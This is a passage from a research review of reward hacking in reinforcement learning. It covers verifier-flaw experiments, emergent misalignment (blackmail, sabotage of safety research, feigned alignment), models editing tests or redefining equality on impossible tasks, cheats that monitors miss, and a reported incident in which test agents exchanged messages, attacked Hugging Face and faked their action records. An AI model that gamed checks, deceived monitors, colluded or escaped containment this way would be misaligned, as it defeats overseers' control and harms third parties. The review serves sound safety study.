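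Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned reward when its answer sorted the original trains correctly, and the other when its answer sorted the renamed trains correctly. For about 250 steps, the first copy's scores before and after renaming rose together. After that, its reward kept rising but its score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second copy showed almost no gap at any stage.

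So the weak verifier caused the shortcut, at least in this one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. The repair was unusually easy because the specification was missing only one requirement, that the answer must not depend on names, and a program can test for that automatically.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

In theory, random verifier errors slow training, while persistent ones can misdirect it. Two groups tested this by corrupting good verifiers.

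Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems. The model made a group of attempts at each problem. In the main series of experiments, the training program reversed every verdict in some groups, chosen at random each time a problem came up. With correct verdicts, the model's score on 90 other problems rose from 0.49 to about 0.89. When 20 percent of the groups were reversed, the final score was within 0.01 of that, and at 30 percent it was about 0.02 lower. At 40 percent and above, the final score was substantially lower.

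The arithmetic explains why so much corruption did so little. Training compares each attempt with the average of its group, and the difference, called the advantage $A$, determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours that attempt. Reversing all the verdicts turns $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average push is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A.$$

At 20 percent the push still has 60 percent of its strength and points the right way. It disappears at 50 percent.

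The title is stronger than the experiment can support. Because there were only a few runs, the true loss at 20 percent could be nearly three points. Reversing single attempts or single test results at a rate of just 10 percent led to losses of two to three points, with two runs of each. Plesner and colleagues also state that they did not model persistent errors.

Egashira and colleagues did. They trained a small Qwen model (1.7 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to add and subtract long decimals. With an exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent. Random errors only delayed this. They then gave the verifier faults that it repeated every time:

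| Persistent fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Rises, then levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Rises, then levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

Qwen got around the ban on English by learning to answer in Chinese, and Olmo did so by repeating English words until the language detector misclassified its text. Both could then keep learning arithmetic, which is why wrongful rejections did little lasting harm.

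The words "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because they came with different habits. A model that opens with "Certainly!" usually goes on to do the sum properly, whereas the model that had to mention "python" started writing fake code that ended with an invented result. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are correct overall, but the figure is 30 percent for answers that begin with "Certainly" and only 5 percent for those with fake code. Training that makes every answer begin with "Certainly" raises accuracy to 30 percent, and the gains stop there because every answer already earns the reward. If training makes every answer use fake code instead, accuracy falls to 5 percent. Egashira and colleagues confirmed the pattern with many other phrases. The effect depended on how common the habit was at the start and whether answers that showed it were better or worse than average.

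Their most awkward finding for developers is that a verifier with fewer errors can do more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides. But training with it went worse, apparently because it steadily pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low.

### An exact reward beside weaker ones

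In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built weak verifiers that resemble the ones developers use. The model has to say whether a set of rules blocks an AI agent's request and name the features that decide it. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target, which makes 124,416 possible combinations. Because the rules are a small program, a computer can work out exactly which features matter and compute the true score of every answer.

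The true score combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that matter, and recall $R$ is the share of the needed features that the model cites. Apart from small penalties, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the decision on a request depends on three features. An answer that cites only two of them has precision $P=1$ and recall $R=2/3$, for an F1 score of 0.80. An answer that cites all three and five irrelevant ones has $P=3/8$ and $R=1$, for an F1 score of about 0.55. But a verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision gives the second answer the maximum score and ranks it above the first.

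The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which started with a true score of 0.731, for 150 steps against each verifier. With the exact reward it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The seven weaker verifiers led to four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the verifier did | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Asked only whether the cited features were enough | 0.639 and 0.667 |
| Padding | Measured recall and ignored precision | 0.692 |
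| Stalled training | Checked only the decision to allow or block | 0.714 |
| Diluted training | Misread each feature at random, 15 or 30 percent of the time | 0.641 to 0.678 |
| Little or no harm | Used rules with one missing, confused similar features, or relied on a language model to read the answer | 0.806 to 0.875 |

In the padding runs, the model learned to cite seven or eight features, and one weak verifier scored its answers at 0.940 when their true score was 0.667. Training stalled under the verifier that checked only decisions, because the model already got nearly all of them right. In 137 of 150 steps, the model had nothing to learn from because every attempt in a group earned the same reward. The diluted runs do not contradict Plesner and colleagues. Misreading each of ten features 15 percent of the time corrupts about 80 percent of the answers, since $1-0.85^{10}\approx 0.80$.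 With a misreading rate of 5 percent, the model still reached 0.821.

Arunkumar and colleagues could roughly predict the outcome before training. They showed each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher, which they call the selection error $s$. If $u$ is the share of training steps in which the attempts earned different rewards, the loss compared with exact training was approximately

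$$\text{loss}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate answers and 0.77 for those that underrate them. An overrating verifier pays for some bad habit that the model can pick up, while an underrating one mostly wastes good examples.

They then repeated the work with different software, two models and several settings. The verifier that encouraged padding caused losses in all ten runs, and clear losses in seven. Overrating verifiers again did more damage than the other kind. But the losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for the difference. Another model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost very little when it started out weak and much more when it started out better, which suggests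 that a model needs some skill before it can exploit the flaw. These results make the ranking of verifiers worth taking seriously, but the formula is not yet usable. None of the models trained in the study had more than 4 billion parameters.

### Ordinary tests with ordinary gaps

Researchers planted the errors in these last three experiments, whereas Zhang used gaps that programmers had accidentally left in the tests for 250 short Python tasks. Zhang trained one copy of a model against the original tests, about three per task, and another against roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang repeated the design with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, committing to them and to the criteria for success before collecting the data.

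About 15 percent of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the larger test set. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the main model and judged 48 percent to be actually wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or the program was too slow. The rewarded errors clustered on particular tasks. On tasks where an audit before training had found leaks, 46 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks.

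Yet the model trained on weak tests scored only 0.2 points below the other on 292 new tasks, and the gap is probably below 0.75 points according to the preregistered analysis. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the limit for calling the weak tests harmless. But training improved both models by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

The wrong programs also did not become more common as training went on. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones, and gives three reasons:

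- The share of rewarded errors was at its long-run level from the first steps.
- On the task with the most lasting errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick.
- Before any training, the models already made the same kinds of mistake. Among untrained programs that passed the weak tests, the typical wrong result was at least as common as after training on 9 of the 11 tasks examined.

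This result is close to the theory's pure filter, in which training removes failing answers without changing the mix of accepted ones. The result held even though, in 12 to 14 percent of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests and the whole update favoured those programs. Runs of 800 steps in the two other models also showed no growth, though in one of them the analysis would probably have missed a four-point rise.

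Zhang limits the claims to small models, short tasks and short training, with good reason. A model that can barely solve a task is unlikely to find weaknesses in its tests. Rajan's audit found that a stronger model could get wrong patches past the same tests far more often than a weaker one, so a stronger model may be able to exploit a gap in the tests that has no effect at 1.5 billion parameters.

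### A few bad examples

What a model saw before reinforcement learning began can also affect whether it learns to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with a number game. The model must combine some numbers to reach a target, using each once. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, the answer is 2 × 3 + 7. The model receives the puzzle and the test in separate files and can edit both. It can cheat by changing the target to 12 and answering 2 + 3 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. The reward depends on the test, and the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

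Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. For the next experiment, the researchers first trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, including about 1.2 percent that passed because o4-mini had cheated without being asked to.

Those 190 or so examples were enough to lead some models to cheat later. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated after imitation, but during reinforcement learning their cheating rates reached 80 to 90 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 96 percent in the final evaluation. As Qwen2.5-7B cheated more, it became worse at solving the puzzles honestly. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples but hardly ever cheated, and some smaller models stayed below 20 percent. In a further test with 2,000 examples, small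 models started cheating sooner when a larger share of the examples showed cheating.

The examples also determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on its own always changed the target instead.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. Among programs that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before this training to 38 percent after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models usually cheated by copying expected answers into the program, a different trick from the one they had practised. This is evidence that training made them more inclined to cheat in general, as well as teaching them a habit in one game. These figures depend on another language model's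 judgment of what counts as cheating, which agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

### Why errors take over in some experiments

Weak verifiers led to anything from no visible change to almost constant cheating. Model size does not explain the difference. In the train puzzles the smallest GPT-5 model used the shortcut most, but in the number game some of the larger models were the most susceptible. Length of training does not explain it either, because the padding appeared within 150 steps, while the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment had not spread after 800 steps.

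A better explanation is whether one habit earns reward on every task:

| Experiment | Model size | Steps | Habit that pays on every task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 | None found | No growth in errors |
| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | 500 | Listing the examples | Shortcut spread after step 250 |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 | A word, or a near miss | Accuracy stalled or collapsed |
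| Arunkumar and colleagues | 4 billion | 150 | Citing nearly every feature | True score fell |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 3–8 billion | About 600 | Editing a file | Constant cheating in some models, almost none in others |

This agrees with the results from the small network that Li and colleagues trained to multiply, where shared errors became more common and scattered ones disappeared. The errors in Zhang's wrong programs were scattered.

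The model's access to the verifier matters for the same reason, since a model that can edit the test file can use the same cheat on every task. Access alone is not enough, though, because most models in the number game could edit the files but did not learn to do so until they had seen examples. A model can earn reward only for a cheat it tries. Longer training and larger model size both make it more likely to try one, which is presumably why Olmo 3.1 began to list trains when Olmo 3 had not.

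These experiments differ in many ways at once, so the explanation remains an interpretation of their results. Researchers could test it by repeating Zhang's comparison with a much larger model, training it for much longer, and adding one flaw that all the test suites share.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In those experiments, the worst result of using a weak verifier was a model that was bad at its task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious result in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025). They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its earlier training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's own training and were vulnerable to those cheats.

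The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage research on AI safety. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, is called emergent misalignment. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

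In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model about ten times the size of most of those above. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by storing the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at both. After 24 training steps, it cheated almost every time.

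The researchers then tested the model in three ways. In one test, an AI auditor played out 101 scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. In another, the model worked for a company about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and could use blackmail to stop the installation. In the third, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if another human manager was caught breaking the law, and it could fabricate the evidence. Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly worse overall. Scores did not worsen in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in runs on a repaired version of the tasks.

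The comparison with repaired tasks shows that a better verifier can protect a model's dispositions as well as its outputs. But the setting was extreme, because cheating was the only way to earn reward and the hints made it obvious. The misconduct also took place in invented scenarios, and a language model graded it. The experiment shows that the spread can happen in a second model, but provides little evidence of how often it happens in commercial training.

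The likely explanation is that the model has learned from human writing that people who rig tests also do other dishonest things, so training it to rig tests also makes it more dishonest in other ways. If so, it matters whether the rewarded act looks like cheating. Ending a program before its tests run looks like cheating to almost anyone, but a good-faith attempt with a mistake that three tests happen to miss does not. Zhang suggests that rewarding such mistakes may not make a model more dishonest in other ways, but didn't test this. Helff and colleagues didn't check whether the model that listed trains behaved worse elsewhere. Its shortcut looks more like cheating than the missed mistake does, but less than ending the program early.

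### Which remedies worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies: preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and telling it during training that cheating was allowed. The third, called inoculation prompting, follows from the explanation above. If the instructions permit a shortcut, a model that takes it is still following instructions, so it is less likely to become dishonest in general.

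Jose and Stastny got the same result. One of their prompts told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model kept cheating, but its misconduct score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny report that Satvik Golechha and colleagues, who also published an open replication in 2026, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Nobody has explained the disagreement. Even where inoculation works, the developer still has a model whose code may not do what it should.

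The remedies for cheating itself are more straightforward. Khalifa and colleagues compared several on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated most after imitating o4-mini:

| Remedy | Cheating | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before imitation | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Reduce the reward when the model tampers with a file | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Permit cheating in training, then withdraw permission | Nearly gone afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
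| Forbid cheating, mild wording | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Forbid cheating, strict wording | Below 20% | Fell to zero |

Cleaning the examples worked best, and developers only have to do it once. However, it requires a better check than the original test, which all the cheating examples had passed. Penalizing tampering requires detecting it during training. This is easy in the number game, where a program can compare the files before and after. The penalty also cut cheating on ordinary programming problems from 38 to 15 percent, but it would not prevent wrong answers that leave the files alone.

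Developers can use an exact verifier occasionally if running it all the time would take too many resources. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier at one step in ten largely restored progress in runs that had levelled off, but it had to be used at every second step in runs heading for collapse. In most cases, the model kept using the magic word but also learned to do the arithmetic correctly, so its answers satisfied both the faulty verifier and the exact one.

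Human examples can replace some exact checking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that adds a learned reward for answers that resemble human demonstrations. On the number game, this method did nearly as well as training on the true reward and led to very little cheating, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. According to the paper, this depends on the demonstrations containing the right behaviour.

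Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance, in case someone else later trained it on flawed tasks. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. By every direct measure, the model adopted this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for a model that had never seen the documents. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had made the model more willing to interfere with the monitoring system.

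The same researchers also used invented documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model did not already associate with it, and those views appeared after training. Invented documents could add a new association but could not remove the existing one between cheating and misconduct. A developer who only asked the model what it thought of cheating would have concluded that the protection had worked.

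## Reward hacking in released models and real incidents

In a training experiment, researchers know which flaw they put in the verifier. People who test a released model seldom know how its developer trained it, so they can see whether it cheats but usually not why.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an early account in June 2025, "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking". In one of its tasks, the model has to speed up a program that trains another model, while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. The scorer times the program and compares the result with a reference copy, so a model can cheat by handing in that copy and skipping the training. METR found cheating in almost 100 percent of attempts at this task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 also tampered with the function that scorers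 use to measure time. METR looked for cheating by flagging abnormally high scores and by having classifiers and a language model judge the attempts. These methods work well on blatant cheats but could miss a cheat with an ordinary score and a plausible explanation.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Researchers can detect reward hacking without relying on judges by setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, to contradict the task descriptions. If a description asks for a sorting program but the test expects it to turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 3, 2], for example, a correct program fails. The researchers told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passes has broken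 its instructions.

In one version of each task, the researchers changed one expected result. In this version, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks. In the other version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. GPT-5 then cheated on 54 percent of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 percent and o3 on 49 percent. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

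The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did that too, but also wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted the test's calls to a function to give a different answer the second time, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

Modest changes to the setup made a large difference on the tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | Another model |
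|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | o3: above 85% → 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | o3: 49% → 12% |

The loosest instructions told the model to "pass all tests", so a model that passed them all was following part of its instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85 percent of the time without this phrase in the instructions. The strict version told the model to stop if it found a faulty test and explain the fault. The option to ask for a human reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models.

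Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on each failure, raised the average honest pass rate from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

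The models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy. This may be because a model has to understand a program fairly well before it can cheat on its tests.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat when an honest solution exists. But they are relevant to ordinary work, because developers set impossible tasks by accident, as the audits of SWE-bench showed.

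### Newer models and different definitions

Cheating has continued in newer models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in eight settings, some unrelated to programming. Every leading model exploited flaws in the specifications, Grok 4 most often. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five models it tested from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string within stated rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

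AISI and Zhong and colleagues measure cheating differently, so their results don't show that GPT-5.4 is more honest than GPT-5, which cheated on 76 percent of one set of impossible tasks. AISI's tasks have a legitimate route to the flag, and AISI counts actions outside the rules, while Zhong and colleagues count passes on impossible tasks. The American standards agency NIST defines cheating more broadly, so a model can cheat without breaking any explicit rule in its instructions, whether or not it understands that it is cheating.

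NIST's approach suits people who want to know whether a score is valid. If a model looks up the published fix for a bug, its score doesn't measure its ability to fix bugs, even if nobody told it not to look. People who want to know about the model's dispositions need to find out what it understood, which is harder. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models in AISI's tests called their own cheating wrong less than half the time when asked about it afterwards. That could mean they were hiding it, or that they didn't regard it as cheating.

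The setup also affects comparisons between models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested older models in four scenarios. It found that o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, but that the models' behaviour was sensitive to changes in the scenario. A ranking that holds across several setups is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

### Three scores for one model

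Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts the model extracted information about a hidden test suite, and in another it obtained hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

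| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In a simplified example, a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person two days. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its time horizon depends on how the cheating is counted. If cheating counts as failure, the model solves 6 of 20, or 30 percent, and its horizon is below two days. If cheating counts as success, it solves 14 of 20, or 70 percent, and its horizon is above two days. If the cheating attempts are dropped, it solves 6 of 12, or 50 percent, and its horizon is exactly two days.

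METR usually counts cheating as failure, which probably underestimates ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts removes evidence where it is scarcest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this meant discarding data from some of METR's most informative tasks. METR had no usable data left for several of the long ones, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

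The highest figure is roughly what METR would have reported if it had trusted its automatic scorer, and it is about 24 times the lowest. Automatic scoring normally lets evaluators run many tasks without reading the answers. Here they could not interpret the scores until someone had looked for cheating, and even then METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals by relying on long-term trends and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

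### Cheating that nobody notices

METR could correct only for the cheating it detected. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a monitor misses by giving language models records of attempts that had passed impossible tests, and were therefore certain to be cheating. The monitors recognised 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger programs of SWE-bench. If $c$ is the true cheating rate and $d$ the share of cheats that a monitor catches, the observed rate, ignoring false alarms, is

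$$c_{\text{observed}}=d\,c.$$

An observed rate of 10 percent on tasks like those from SWE-bench would then mean a true rate of about 15 to 24 percent.

A monitor missed one case in which Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to make a program stop using two outdated settings. The altered test required the program to prefer an outdated setting when both were present. The model satisfied the test and justified the result as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work, and the monitor accepted this. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

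*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for programming agents, compared three ways of detecting cheating: a language model as judge, extra hidden tests, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective on clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. This fits the results on ImpossibleBench, where the monitors did well on short programs and the cheats they missed mostly looked like reasonable engineering.

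Monitors can also read a model's reasoning, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. So when detected cheating falls, a model may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggests OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct. Impossible tasks help because a pass shows that the model cheated, even without a monitor. However, a model that recognises such a task as a test may behave better on it than elsewhere. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and was often aware of its situation.

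### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model must attack a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

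Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they took part because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

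Many of these agents had impossible tasks, in which the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. Within hours they worked out how to produce valid flags without attacking the target. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to defeat it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

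OpenAI's technical report instead says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues' account explains more of the evidence, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and a flag by itself was easy to produce. Their account still deserves some caution, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They often found its analysis unreliable, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents, some of which were copies of itself. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task.

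The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked results, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. When the agents explained why, they said it was to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no case of an agent trying to deceive people. But a method developed to deceive a scorer could also mislead human overseers, who use such records too.

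### The tasks or the test environment?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), no model had ever produced a correct answer, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks may merely be very hard, but many agents concluded in their transcripts that their task could not be done.

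Containment also failed well before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, after agents took control of an internal system, staff paused some evaluations, then restarted them on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better isolation could have protected Hugging Face without any change to the models or the tasks.

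The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products might also have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that they could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This agrees with the effect of strict instructions on ImpossibleBench. The finding is reassuring for products that keep those instructions, but it also means that the model's good behaviour depends heavily on them.

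Bad containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, the model probed systems outside the task more often as training went on. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to cheat from weak verifiers, and it agrees with the controlled experiments. But OpenAI had no comparison model trained with better verifiers, and the same models had also learned to persist for a long time and to cooperate with other agents, so nobody can say how much the weak verifiers contributed to the escape.

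Impossible tasks also occur outside this evaluation. OpenAI says that, at the scale of its training, unstable systems and subtle mistakes make it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. The first message between agents in May came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach. A developer who trains a model on huge numbers of automatically scored tasks will therefore include some that the model can pass only by cheating, and the scorer will reward the cheating.

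The incident counts against the hope that a stricter scorer is enough to keep a model honest, because the agents believed the scorer was stricter than it was and responded by trying to deceive it. But it provides no evidence against a sound proof checker with a complete specification. The flag was a weak check, since it was supposed to show that an agent had used a particular vulnerability but showed only that the agent had the flag. Nobody had proved anything about the target programs or the scorer, and no gatekeeper limited what the agents' actions could affect.

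An evaluation could instead give agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible. The option to stop and ask for a human worked in a similar way on ImpossibleBench, and did fairly little harm to the models' performance on solvable tasks. In training, however, a model could learn to claim that hard tasks are impossible, so the developer would need to know which claims are true. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, which is at least 269 tasks if each has its own target. OpenAI's models have produced accepted answers to all but 198 of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high, or models have already received credit for about 70 tasks that nobody can solve as intended.

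## Comparisons with human judgement, model judges and process-based feedback

Models can cheat automatic scorers, but that is a reason to prefer other kinds of feedback only if those are harder to cheat. Most work can't be scored automatically, so developers already rely on the alternatives. People rate a model's answers, another model grades them, or an overseer judges the steps that led to them.

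### Human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can therefore earn reward because it is right or because it looks right to a hurried rater.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the difference on two tasks where they knew which outputs were correct. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more for judging correctly. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

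| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. They had not started putting in less effort, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

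The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators resorted to writing a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearly laid out and passed 58 percent of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

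The programming result only partly reflects human approval, because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since evaluators in a pilot had written about two simple tests per program. The test results correlated with a human evaluator's judgements (0.59) almost as well as two evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63), so having a person evaluate a difficult program for ten minutes is in effect similar to running a weak test suite.

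When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models did improve, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is close to a direct comparison between a good check and human approval, and the check did better. However, the models had only 7 billion parameters, and only ten students judged the programs. Evaluators with more time would have caught more errors, but developers can't give an expert a day for each of the many thousands of answers that training requires.

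Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

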